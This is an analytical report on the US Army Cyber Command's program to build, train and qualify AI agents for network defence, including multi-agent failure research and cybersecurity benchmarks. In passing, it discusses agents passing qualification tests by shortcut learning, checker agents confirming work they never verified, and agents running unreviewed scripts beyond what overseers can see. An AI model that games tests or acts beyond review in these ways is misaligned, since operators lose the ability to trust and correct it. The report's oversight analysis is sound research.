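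The 179th Cyber Protection Team has also tried AI. When it practised defending logistics and medical systems in early 2026, it used tools including Google's Gemini to structure planning problems, organise technical data and draft risk management and mission defence plans faster. Soldiers reviewed everything the tools produced, according to Hull. The experiment may have been useful because planning and coordination seem to take up much of a team's time on a mission. Hull doesn't report how much time the soldiers saved or how many errors they found.

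In a 2023 roadmap, ARCYBER expected semi-autonomous agents by 2033. US Cyber Command followed a year later with a separate plan of more than 100 activities, according to *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024). In August 2025, Barrett still described autonomous cyber defence as a long-term aim, according to FedTech. A year later, Eubank said that 17 agentic mission elements were working on the network every day.

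If those elements count as semi-autonomous, the command met the roadmap's target about seven years early. They may well count, since an agent that chooses its own searches under a person's supervision fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But a roadmap target normally implies that a system works to some standard, and ARCYBER has not published a standard for judging its agents. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much faster AI developed than the Army had planned for than of how well the agents perform.

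### Too few trained people

In November 2026 Mark Gorak, a senior official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that the department was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). These figures cover 79 kinds of job across the whole department, so one can't tell from them how many host analysts or data engineers ARCYBER lacks.

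The military caused some of the shortage itself. According to Department of War slides on CYBERCOM 2.0, a plan to reform how the armed services supply people to US Cyber Command, the old system often moved specialists to unrelated jobs after one tour, so their skills faded. Top people often left for private companies at the same point. The plan's remedies include long-term career paths, standard incentive pay and better training. The department had a reason to make the old system look bad, but if its account is even partly right, the Army could ease the shortage by keeping the people it has already trained.

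Those reforms will take years to produce experienced analysts, and Eubank wants help sooner. He told DefenseScoop in August that the command had to "augment" its workforce and that creating and training agents was the "fastest, easiest, smartest, best way" to do so. "Augment" suggests that agents will work beside people. In April, however, he had told reporters that "it's not just about augmenting the human" and that the Army would fall further behind if it did only that, according to Axios. The two remarks are compatible if he expects agents to take over some tasks completely while people move to others.

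The training officials have announced fits that reading. ARCYBER planned a "rigorous" event for September 2026 to teach its staff the basics of AI, including what it can't do for them. AFCEA reported that leaders also wanted to assure the workforce that agents would not replace it. Gorak said AI is becoming a fundamental part of training for every cybersecurity role across the Pentagon. He also wants to hire people through timed tests of the job's actual tasks, with AI to help them.

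None of these officials announced cuts, and the Army was still advertising for civilian analysts in July 2026, after the task force had started building agents for some of the same jobs. Cuts could still come later. If one analyst really can do the work of many, somebody will eventually ask whether the Army needs as many analysts. With one post in ten empty, though, the first savings could come from leaving vacancies unfilled.

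Brown says NimbusAI already lets soldiers spend less time searching for threats and more time judging the ones it finds. But searching is also how junior analysts learn what normal traffic looks like, and the command needs people who know this to notice when an agent is wrong. In its public plans for AI training, the command hasn't yet explained how analysts will learn it.

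## How are the agents built and trained?

ARCYBER was experimenting with agents before it set up Task Force Lexington. According to FedTech, its AI projects in August 2025 included some "agentic" ones at varying stages of maturity. In April 2026 the command gave the work to one small group with no other duties.

### Task Force Lexington

Eubank told DefenseScoop that in August 2026 the task force had eight to ten members and was led by a lieutenant colonel who was about to be promoted. Lawrence, writing in October, gives the leader's rank as colonel. Neither account names the officer.

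Shortly before he spoke in August, Eubank sent the group to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office for bringing commercial technology into the military, to learn from industry AI engineers. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* reports that senior engineers there gave the group technical training. The command has not described what they taught.

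The task force builds agents, builds harnesses and trains the agents. These jobs overlap a good deal, since a model without a harness isn't an agent. For example, if an agent doing a host analyst's work kept missing suspicious programs because its search tool returned only the first 100 records, more training wouldn't help much, and somebody would have to repair the tool.

The group of about ten people is building agents for at least half a dozen work roles while also taking requests from the rest of the command, which range from help with writing situation reports to red teaming. Building their first agents in 45 days is believable if they mostly wrote instructions for existing models and connected them to tools, but much less so if they trained a large model of their own.

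### The training cycle

Eubank described the cycle in a few short sentences in August, which AFCEA quotes, and added some details in October. Put together, his remarks give roughly this sequence:

1. The task force chooses a work role, such as host analyst. The Pentagon defines each role by its tasks and by the knowledge, skills and abilities they require. A guide from the Department of Defense (2025) separates core items from "additional" ones, which have little or no effect on whether a person does the job well.
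2. The agent trains for the role against a "job qualification record", to what Eubank says is the same standard as a human's.
3. It practises in the sandbox. Eubank mentioned this step only in October.
4. It carries out a mission while a person watches, and delivers its results.
5. Human operators check the work. If the agent has made a mistake, it "gets taught" the right way, in Eubank's phrase.
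6. The agent trains again, and the person and the agent move on to the next task.

By October, every team of agents was also checking in daily with a human team, according to Ceder. A board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a task without supervision.

The record in step two belongs to a system that the military built for people. Eubank uses the term "job qualification record", while the U.S. Army's *Michigan Guard Cyber Protection Team Completes First Cyber Certification Test* (2025) uses "Job Qualification Readiness" and a U.S. Cyber Command planning document (2019) uses "Job Qualification Requirements". All three are shortened to JQR and probably refer to much the same thing, a list of what someone in the role must be able to do and an evaluation against it. In Michigan, soldiers of the 172nd Cyber Protection Team took a certification test in March 2025 as part of this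 process.

TechRadar reports that an agent needs JQR approval before it goes on a mission. In the quoted remarks, Eubank says the record and the training come before the mission, but doesn't mention a pass mark or an examiner.

Training for people can be approved at a level above ARCYBER. U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Agreements streamline work role qualifications for Army cyber warriors* (2025) describes a rear admiral from US Cyber Command signing a memorandum that let a basic course for Army cyber warrant officers replace the extra training they had needed to qualify as host or network analysts. Eubank has not said whether US Cyber Command has approved the agents' training in a similar way. If it hasn't, the claim of "the same standard" is ARCYBER's judgement of its own agents.

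### What "retrains itself" could mean

Eubank said in August that after a correction the agent "goes back in and retrains itself", but in October he described people doing the retraining. An Army press release quoted in Southwest Ledger is consistent with both accounts, because it mentions only performance being "evaluated and incorporated into subsequent training". The command has not specified which part of the agent changes.

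If an agent wrongly reports the administrators' nightly software updates as an intrusion, the correction can go in at least four places, and each affects testing differently.

- The trainers could change the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it turns input into output. They would collect corrected examples and adjust the numbers until the model gave the right answers. But the same numbers serve every other task too, so an agent that has learned to ignore updates may have become worse at spotting stolen passwords. Nobody can find that out by reading the numbers. The sensible precaution is to repeat the whole qualification test.
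- They could change its instructions, for example by adding a line that says which server sends out the updates and when. Anyone can read the new line, and anyone can delete it if it causes trouble. It can still have side effects, because the agent may now overlook an intruder who has taken over that server. The testers should at least try cases close to the one they corrected.
- The agent could write itself a note, which the harness would supply on later missions. This is probably the closest match to "retrains itself". It also means that the agent changes as it works, so last month's test describes an agent that no longer quite exists. Two copies that started out identical will come to behave differently if they work at different depots. Testers would have to freeze the notes or keep inspecting them.
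- A programmer could change the tools, perhaps so that the search leaves out updates with a valid digital signature. Ordinary software tests can check whether the tool works. They can't show how the model will use it, and a new tool may let the agent do things that it couldn't do when it qualified.

If operators retrain an agent between tasks, the method is probably quick and doesn't need a machine-learning engineer, which suggests instructions or notes. The command's shortage of computing power also suggests this. But avoiding commercial frontier models may make it easier to change weights, since an organisation can freely alter its own copy of a model, while a vendor's customers can usually do so only in ways the vendor offers. The task force may well use all four methods.

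### Can an agent qualify as a person does?

Because the agents have human work roles, the task force has a ready-made description of each job, and commanders know roughly what to expect from a "host analyst". The roles also limit what each agent is for, which seems to be what Eubank meant when he told the August audience that there were "no rogue things going on here".

A test for people can be short because the examiners already know a lot about people. Pentagon slides hosted by AFCEA (2026) divide qualification into two stages. Candidates first demonstrate their knowledge through education, training or one of 61 recognised certifications, and then show on the job that they can do the work. A model could do very well in the knowledge stage and still be a poor analyst, because the text it learned from probably includes many textbooks and practice questions. Watching it do the job is much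 better evidence, and Eubank's supervised missions resemble the second stage.

Even on the job, an examiner sees only a small sample of the work a candidate will have to do. If the candidate is a person, the examiner can reasonably infer how they would handle the rest. Someone who can trace an intruder through one company's logging software can normally learn another's in a few days, and will notice the difference between them. The examiner also assumes that the candidate will behave much the same next week and will usually ask for help when lost. Lists of core tasks leave out these abilities because nobody needed to write them down.

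A model can lack any of these things and still pass. Training favours whatever pattern gives the right answers on the practice cases, and several patterns may do so. If the red team ran its programs at night in every practice intrusion, an agent that flags only unfamiliar programs running at night would get a perfect score but miss an intruder who works office hours. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. People take shortcuts too, but an examiner can better predict which ones they will take.

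Corrections can make the problem worse. If an agent fails an exercise, receives the right answer and then passes the same exercise, that may only show that the answer is now in its notes. The second test has to use new cases, preferably with differences that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day, the names of the machines or the format of the logs.

Agents are much easier to test in bulk than soldiers. If an agent finds the intruder in 20 out of 20 test cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because an agent with that miss rate would get through 20 cases without a miss about one time in 20. After 300 cases without a miss, the equivalent figure is about 1 per cent. Testing a soldier 300 times is impractical, but an agent can run that many cases overnight once someone has built them. ARCYBER could therefore hold its agents to a stricter standard than its people,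 and there is a good argument that it should. The calculation only works if the cases are a fair sample of real intrusions, and building 300 realistic ones may be the hardest part of the job.

It is also unclear which human standard the agents meet, because Eubank hasn't said which of the proficiency levels in the Department of Defense's qualification manual they reach. The standard for people is changing too, now that the Pentagon is making AI part of the training for every cybersecurity role, as Vincent reported in November.

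### Why the command avoided frontier models

Eubank decided against commercial frontier models partly because of their cost. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because the harness usually sends the record of earlier steps back to the model at every new step. If an investigation has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 200,000 at the last, or about 10 million in total. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, that investigation would cost $30. A thousand a day would cost about $11 million a year, several times the combined value of the Project Griffin awards. The actual cost could be much lower, because vendors often discount text that the model has recently read and a good harness shortens its records.

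Others in the Army have the same worry. Wayne Sok, a product manager for defensive cyber systems, told companies bidding for Griffin that the Army would "have a problem" with a pilot that looked great and then turned out to have an inflated cost, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, said that ARCYBER could not pay for AI work from its operating budget alone, according to Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says* (2026).

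Eubank's other reason was a lack of AI governance. DefenseScoop reports that he said that without it "we're going to price ourselves out of business", so he may have meant rules about who can use which model, for what and at whose expense. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress for a different sort of governance, with new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors.

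Eubank also said that "we're never going to have" enough computing power, which makes the decision harder to assess. A vendor's price per token includes the use of the vendor's computers. If ARCYBER runs models on its own machines, it avoids paying per token but has to find processors, which it says are scarce. Renting computers from a cloud company would ease the shortage, but ARCYBER would have to pay the rent. The command hasn't published a cost comparison or said where its models run.

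Running a model on the Army's own computers has a benefit that Eubank didn't mention, which is that the model stays the same until the Army changes it. Otherwise, a vendor can update or withdraw the model, and an agent that qualified with the old version would then be running on something nobody had tested for the role. The Army's model would probably be less capable than the frontier models, which are by definition the strongest that the companies sell.

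The decision applied only to the command's own agents. On 31 August, less than two weeks after Eubank's remarks, the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and Grok would join Google's Gemini in its department-wide AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### Has the choice of models changed?

On 26 October, Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army would add frontier models to Gatekeeper, a new system for checking software that had opened three days earlier. This could look like a reversal. Gatekeeper is for companies that want to sell software to the Army, which normally wait months for permission to run it on Army networks. A company submits its code, and automated tests look for security problems. The frontier models are supposed to strengthen those tests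 and help decide which problems to fix first. The Army didn't name any models at that point.

Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said on 20 November that the first phase would be with OpenAI and would probably come in the next quarter, meaning early 2027. Harper (2026), in *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*, reports that other commercial and open-source models are likely to follow. Chiulli is also worried about cost, so he doesn't want the models to repeat checks that existing tools already do well. He will encourage software companies to bring their own API keys, the credentials an AI vendor uses to identify and bill a customer, so that those companies pay for the tokens.

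None of this shows that ARCYBER has changed its position. Gatekeeper comes under the chief information officer, works on the commercial internet and examines code that companies have chosen to submit, while Task Force Lexington's agents search military networks for intruders. Neither article connects the two, and Eubank does not appear to have said anything new in public about his choice of models since August. Gatekeeper does show that the Army is willing to use a frontier model for security work when the data is less sensitive and somebody else may pay.

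### What was in use by August 2026

Besides the 17 mission elements, the command had agents doing red-team work by August. Agents were also helping with cybersecurity risk management, according to TechRadar.

The accounts of the red team differ slightly. AFCEA reports "an agentic red team", which sounds like a complete unit, while DefenseScoop says agents had taken on red-team roles, perhaps alongside people. Pugh also wants separate agentic "purple teams" to assess the security of the Army's network and its vendors. AFCEA lists these teams among his office's newer projects.

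A red team of agents could be very useful for training the other agents. Testers know in advance what traces its attacks leave, so they can count how many the hunting agents miss. Eubank has not said whether the task force uses the red team this way. If it does, the hunting agents also need to face human attackers, or they may learn to catch only other agents.

It is less clear whether the cyber protection mission elements that Eubank mentioned alongside the agentic ones consisted of agents or people. DefenseScoop's wording seems to include them in the 17, which may mean they were agents too. AFCEA lists them separately, so they could be the human ones the Army has had for years. But AFCEA presents the whole list as something that ARCYBER "now also has", which would be an odd way to introduce existing units. Both versions are paraphrases, so their exact wording can't settle the question.

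If agents already filled some protection-team elements in August, ARCYBER's October plan for a full team of agents extended an existing arrangement. If people filled them, the October announcement was the first public sign that the command wanted agents in a Cyber Protection Team.

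## What would a team made entirely of agents look like?

ARCYBER says it has mapped a full set of roles for its all-agent team, but Lawrence names only two, network analyst and analytic support. The command hasn't explained how the agents would divide a mission or pass work to one another. Anything more detailed is a reconstruction based on manuals for human teams and research into groups of agents.

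### What each agent could do

An agent can most easily take over work if all the information it needs is already in the data. Combat Forces Command's *Defensive Cyberspace Operations for Space (DCO-S)* (2025), a Space Force manual for similar crews, separates much of that work from the rest. Its threat hunters form a hypothesis and plan the hunt. Its operators carry out "directed" searches and directed action against accounts, files and processes, so somebody has already settled what to look for and where. On that basis, the roles in an Army team might divide like this:

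| Role | What an agent could do from data alone | What needs a person | What is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | Draft plans, orders and task lists | Agreeing the scope with the network's owner; issuing orders | Whether the agent would question ambiguous guidance |
| All-source analyst | Compare intelligence reports with traces on the network | Persuading other agencies to share more | Which secret material the agent may read |
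| Data engineer | Put logs into one format; notice machines that have stopped sending records | Installing or repairing sensors | How well the agent copes with old, undocumented equipment |
| Network analyst | Map the network; work out a baseline; trace connections | Connecting equipment; asking administrators about local habits | Whether the agent can tell an odd habit from an intrusion |
| Host analyst | Examine programs, accounts and logs | Getting at a machine that is offline | Which scripts the agent may write and run |
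| Analytic support officer | Build and test statistical searches | Deciding how many missed intrusions to risk for fewer false alarms | How to score a search when nobody knows how many intruders there are |
| Mission element lead | Assign tasks, track progress and draft briefings | Agreeing rules with the owner; accepting risk | How much daily direction a coordinating agent could take over |

Air Combat Command's manual requires a crew to get its squadron commander's approval and the network owner's consent before running an unapproved outside program on the owner's network, but this rule applies to compiled programs. The manual leaves scripts, the short pieces of code that analysts write as they work, out of the configuration it monitors. That seems reasonable for a person who writes a few a day, but an agent could write hundreds and run them before anyone had read one.

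People would also be involved at each of the six steps in the joint doctrine:

1. Objectives, effects and guidance. An agent's alert could trigger the mission, but a commander has to decide whether it justifies sending a team and what the team should achieve.
2. Terrain identification and prioritisation. Agents could map the network and work out which machines the others depend on. The data probably wouldn't show which shipments a division needs most this week, so somebody there would have to tell them.
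3. Capability analysis and force allocation. An agent could estimate how many copies of each agent the job needs. People from both organisations would agree the scope.
4. Orders production and dissemination. An agent could draft in minutes an order that an officer then has to read and issue.
5. Tactical planning and mission execution. Somebody has to bring the team's hardware and plug it in, unless suitable sensors are already there. Human teams sometimes rebuild their kit on site because the network isn't what they expected, as Rykowski told C4ISRNET. Air Force crews must also assess the risk to the owner's network before they start. The agents could then search by themselves, but clearing would need the owner's agreement.
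6. Assessment. Agents could repeat the intruder's steps and report which ones still work. The headquarters would judge whether that was good enough.

Some of these limits are physical, since software can't carry a server into a building. Others are rules about who issues an order or accepts a risk, which the Army could change, but it would still need somebody to answer for the outcome. According to Wleklinski and colleagues, the doctrine makes one organisation accountable for each product of a mission. An agent can write the product but can't take that responsibility. An "all-agent" team would therefore probably have at least a human lead and a human technician, even if agents did all the analysis.

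Practice in a sandbox may not settle the unclear cases. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) call the gap between simulated and live networks the most pressing limitation of defensive agents. Simulations often assume complete information about the network, while real defenders work with partial, noisy and late records. The paper mainly refers to agents that learn by trial and error inside a simulation. Agents built on language models may adapt better to an unfamiliar network, but a sandbox with unrealistically clean data would still overstate their ability.

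### Ways to organise the agents

On a division's logistics network, the agents could share out a hunt in several ways:

- One coordinator with specialists. The coordinator asks a data agent for every scheduled task that started a recently copied file. It sends the suspicious matches to a host agent and asks a network agent where those machines connected. Each specialist returns the machine, account and time, with a pointer to the original record, and the coordinator chooses the next question.
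- A fixed sequence. The data agent prepares the records, the network agent marks unusual connections, the host agent examines the machines at either end and a last agent writes the report. This is easy to test, but it suits hunting badly, because a finding often sends the analysts back to an earlier step.
- Agents that check each other. Several host agents examine the same 400 matches separately, then compare their answers or criticise one another's reasoning.

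Whatever the arrangement, the agents have to summarize their findings in messages, and details get lost. Suppose one depot has sent no records for weeks, but the data agent reports only "all available logs processed". The team will then report that the depot is clean, even if every later agent does its job perfectly.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a group of agents is worthwhile. They compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. The groups had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agents. On financial analysis, groups with a coordinator scored an average of 63 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for single agents. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, single agents scored 57 per cent, groups with a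 coordinator 28 per cent, and groups whose agents worked separately 17 per cent. A single agent could make an item in three moves, but the coordinator assigned one agent to make it and two others to look up the recipe and check the inventory, which was unnecessary.

Hunting resembles both tasks. Searching 40 depots for the same trace is easy to split among agents, like gathering financial information. Working back from a scheduled task to the email that let the intruder in is sequential, and one agent with all the evidence may do it better than several agents. The best design might therefore use many agents to search and one to investigate.

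If so, matching one agent to each human role could be a mistake. Human teams have separate host and network analysts partly because few people can master both jobs, but a single model may know enough to do either. The Army might still keep the roles apart for other reasons, such as giving each agent narrow permissions or testing it against a known standard. Specialisation can also help, as in a study cited by Dotterrer and colleagues in which cooperating specialist agents exploited previously unknown flaws more effectively than a single agent.

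The results from Kim and colleagues don't settle how to design the team. On the test closest to a CPT's work, a set of command-line tasks that includes system administration and security, coordinated groups scored 19 per cent lower than the single agent, but each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. Groups also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than 45 per cent of the tasks. The models tested are more than a year old, so today's single agents would exceed 45 per cent more often. However, the fixed budget left each member of a group with less computing power, and an army can pay for more.

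### How groups of agents fail

The most detailed catalogue of failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected 1,642 execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did, from seven frameworks for building groups of agents. Depending on the framework, between 41 and 86.7 per cent of the tasks failed. With the help of expert annotators, the researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds, in three groups:

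- Poor system design, for example when a network agent runs the same search again and again.
- Misalignment between agents, as when a host agent ignores a network agent's warning, or guesses what an unclear request means.
- Poor verification, as when a checking agent confirms that an intruder has gone after reading only the report from the agent that did the clearing.

The traces come from older models, so their failure rates are a poor guide to a team built in 2026, but newer models still fail in some of the same ways. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same catalogue of failures to agents that carry out investigations, and compared their failed runs with their successful ones. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a wrong verification occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs but only 14 per cent of successful ones. Two other models showed similar gaps. Repeated steps occurred in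 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones, so they may be mostly harmless. If ARCYBER can fix only one of these problems, verification looks like the better choice.

More discussion between agents can make the outcome worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Groups more often failed because they didn't correct an error or reached a bad consensus than because of mistakes in the first round. Many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's answers, and some groups suppressed a correct minority answer. The study looked only at failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often discussion rescues a group from a mistake.

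*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found examples of both problems among agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. Later agents in a fixed sequence answered confidently without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. When agents criticised one another, a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, but the same problems could occur in a hunt. One host agent might notice the clerk's account working at midnight, four others might call it a software update, and the report might never mention the disagreement. A safer design would send a person both the majority's answer and the dissenting finding.

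Failures in a group of agents can also be hard to see. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error message. In a hunt, a badly written search that returns nothing gives the same result as a good search of a clean network.

Even when people know that a run has failed, they may not know which agent to retrain. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested an automated method for identifying that agent. In one setting, the method identified the responsible agent in 52 to 69 per cent of cases and the decisive step in only 23 to 38 per cent. This is a problem for the task force's training cycle, which depends on correcting the agent that made the mistake.

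The agents qualify one work role at a time, which isn't enough to qualify them as a team. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a group can fail in ways that its members don't when they work alone. Even after a host agent and a network agent had each passed their own tests, ARCYBER would have to test them together, and test them again when it changed either one.

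### The arithmetic of a long mission

Small error rates compound over a long chain of steps. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. For 126 steps, the number of tasks in the human process, the chance is 0.98¹²⁶, or about 8 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing all 126 without an error, the agents would need a success rate of about 99.92 per cent at each step.

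Checking changes this a great deal. Suppose that a second agent catches 90 per cent of the errors, never rejects good work and sends each faulty step back for one more try. The remaining errors are those the checker misses (0.2 per cent of steps) and those where the second try fails as well (0.036 per cent). Another method is to have three agents do every step and take the majority's answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus of this kind as a better route to reliability than improving each agent. But both methods work much less well if the errors aren't independent:

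| Arrangement | Errors left per step | 20 steps all succeed | 126 steps all succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | 2% | 67% | 8% |
| Checker catches 90%; second try is independent | 0.24% | 95% | 74% |
| Checker catches 90%; second try repeats the error half the time | 1.1% | 80% | 25% |
| Majority of three; errors are independent | 0.12% | 98% | 86% |
| Majority of three; half of each agent's errors are common to all three | 1.0% | 81% | 27% |

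A second try could easily repeat the error. An agent that misreads an unusual log format will probably misread it again, and a checker built on the same model may misread it too.

These percentages are not forecasts. The 98 per cent is an assumption, people would do many of the 126 tasks, and an agent may need dozens of steps for one task. The steps also affect one another. A wrong map of the network spoils every search that relies on it, but a network analyst may notice a connection that exposes the host analyst's mistake. A real mission can succeed despite a failed step because people notice problems and go back. An all-agent team would need to do the same, and the research on failed groups suggests this is one of the harder things to get right.

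### When every agent has the same blind spots

ARCYBER hasn't said whether its agents share a model. The task force has about ten people and too little computing power, so it has good reason to use only one or two models. Ten host agents running on the same model could all miss the same intruder.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated how much such copies add. Agents running on the same model had an error correlation of 0.68, where 0 means their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they always make them together. By a standard formula, N agents with correlation ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies are worth about 1.4. A market of ten agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the market showed no improvement.

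Mixing four model families helped a little, lowering the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models make many of the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

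None of these studies involved hunting for intruders, so the numbers may not apply to it. Human analysts share blind spots too, particularly if they took the same course, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of analysts and models on this kind of work. But the Army shouldn't assume that models from three vendors will make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers can overstate diversity, and that an audit should measure how the models behave and whether they fail together. ARCYBER could do this by testing each model on the same planted intrusions and recording which ones they all miss.

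A team may benefit more from using different kinds of evidence than from using different models. Host and network records already give it two views of the same intrusion. Conventional detection software and the local administrators provide more evidence that doesn't depend on a language model.

### Speed, cost and numbers

The Army would gain most from agents in the parts of a mission that consist of reading. Agents don't need the rest periods that Air Force crews get after a 12-hour shift, and a commander could have 50 copies search 50 depots at once instead of choosing which to search first. Once an agent worked well, copying it would take minutes, while a new analyst needs months of training. A larger team of agents could also test several hypotheses at once, while a human team has to pick the most likely one.

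Coordination reduces the savings. Kim and colleagues measured an overhead of 58 per cent for agents that worked separately, 285 per cent for groups with a coordinator and 515 per cent for groups that had a coordinator and also talked among themselves. If token costs rose in proportion, an investigation that cost one agent $30 would cost a coordinated group about $115. That may still be cheap compared with an analyst's salary, but it becomes a serious expense if the group investigates thousands of false alarms a day.

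The time agents could save depends on how much of a mission is spent on analysis. If analysis takes eight days of the 28-day best case, the mission would still take 20 days even if agents did the analysis instantly.

To do much better, the Army would have to replace visiting teams with permanent ones. Human CPTs make short visits because there are too few of them to stay. Agents could remain on every network that has suitable sensors, learn what is normal there and skip most of the survey when an incident occurs. The 17 mission elements that search the DODIN every day may be an early version of this. But a permanent team of agents would need standing permission from each network's owner, and someone on duty at all hours who could decide whether to disconnect the shipment database.

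## How well do AI agents do this kind of work?

Independent tests suggest that AI agents are good at answering specific questions about an intrusion someone has already found. They do much worse when nobody tells them where to look, which is how a CPT has to hunt. None of the tests covers ARCYBER's own agents, and the only public figures on those agents come from Eubank's remarks.

### Two days against six months

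Eubank said at AUSA that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytic support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so the agent would be about 60 times as fast. Measured in hours worked, it would be about 21 times as fast, because the officer would have worked about 1,000 hours and an agent running day and night would have worked 48.

Neither calculation includes the time it takes to check the result. If an officer needs ten days for that, the job takes 12 days and the speed-up falls to about ten times. If half of the agent's results are also useless and the officer has to redo the work from scratch, the average rises to about 75 days and the speed-up falls to less than two times. The ten days and the 50 per cent are invented, as Ceder reports no checking time or error rate from Eubank.

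Eubank didn't name the task either. A very large speed-up is easy to believe if the task was mostly writing programs to sort through logs, because current models write code quickly. But if the officer spent the six months deciding which unusual log entries were intrusions, the test results below are a reason to doubt it.

His other figure is the 45 days the task force took to create agents that mimicked human workflows. This measures how fast the task force works, but not how well the agents find intruders, because an agent can follow every step of an analyst's workflow and still miss one.

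### Questions about a known incident

Some of the early tests were exams. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gave models reports on malicious software and on threats, followed by multiple-choice questions. To get a question right, a model had to choose every correct option and no wrong ones. The models, which are now old, got 23 to 34 per cent of the malware questions right and 43 to 53 per cent of the threat intelligence questions. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from the research lab of the security company SentinelOne, objects that an exam leaves out most of what happens in a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts watch over an organisation's networks. A model taking the exam doesn't have to find the right logs or decide when to stop and ask for help.

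In later tests, the agent has to search for the answer. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight attacks on a fictional company and put its logs into a database of 57 tables. Each question describes one alert and asks for a fact several steps away, such as the identity of an account the intruder used later. The agent writes database queries until it has an answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one can earn 0.4 for including the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, about twice the 0.293 of the much older GPT-4o. Because the average can include partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5 answered at most 61 per cent of the questions correctly.

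In another experiment with GPT-4o, the researchers removed the alerts from the company's ordinary detection tools, and the average score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. When they kept the alerts and removed the raw logs instead, the average rose to 0.459. This was partly because they had built the questions from the alerts. The result is still a concern for using agents in a CPT, because the team hunts for what detection tools have missed and may have no alerts to start from.

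*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a study by Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, tested AI models on 25 whole incidents, most of them from platforms that train junior analysts. The incidents had 229 questions in all. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82 per cent of the questions in each incident but got every question right in only eight incidents. GPT-5's average was almost as high, and it got every question right in five.

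If errors were independent, a model that answered 82 per cent of questions correctly would complete only about four of the 25 incidents, which had about nine questions each. Claude completed eight because its mistakes were clustered. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious file from the network records also gets the later questions about that file wrong. The same clustering would make a long mission more likely to succeed completely than if errors were independent, but the missions that failed would contain many errors.

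*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports the highest scores. In July, the researchers tested much newer models on 31 questions about two intrusions at a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 per cent of the points, and its run cost less than $30 in model and search fees. However, the questions and answers have been public since 2017, so the models may have seen them in training. To check, the researchers asked the same questions without giving the models any logs or tools, and Opus 4.8 still earned 50 per cent. Claude Fable 5 earned only 14.6 per cent without logs or tools and 88.4 per cent with them, so its result is better evidence that a model can investigate, even though its final score was lower than Opus 4.8's.

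The agents got even that result with a lot of help. For 23 of the 31 questions, they received the answers to earlier ones, and after a wrong answer they could get a hint, with some points deducted.

### Hunting without a lead

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave agents a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the malicious events, without guiding questions or hints about what had happened. The attacks came from recordings of 106 real procedures. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8 per cent of the malicious events on average, and no run found them all. The researchers said that a model fit to work unsupervised should find at least half of the malicious events for every attacker tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Opus 4.6 met that threshold for five of 13 tactics, and the other four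 models met it for none.

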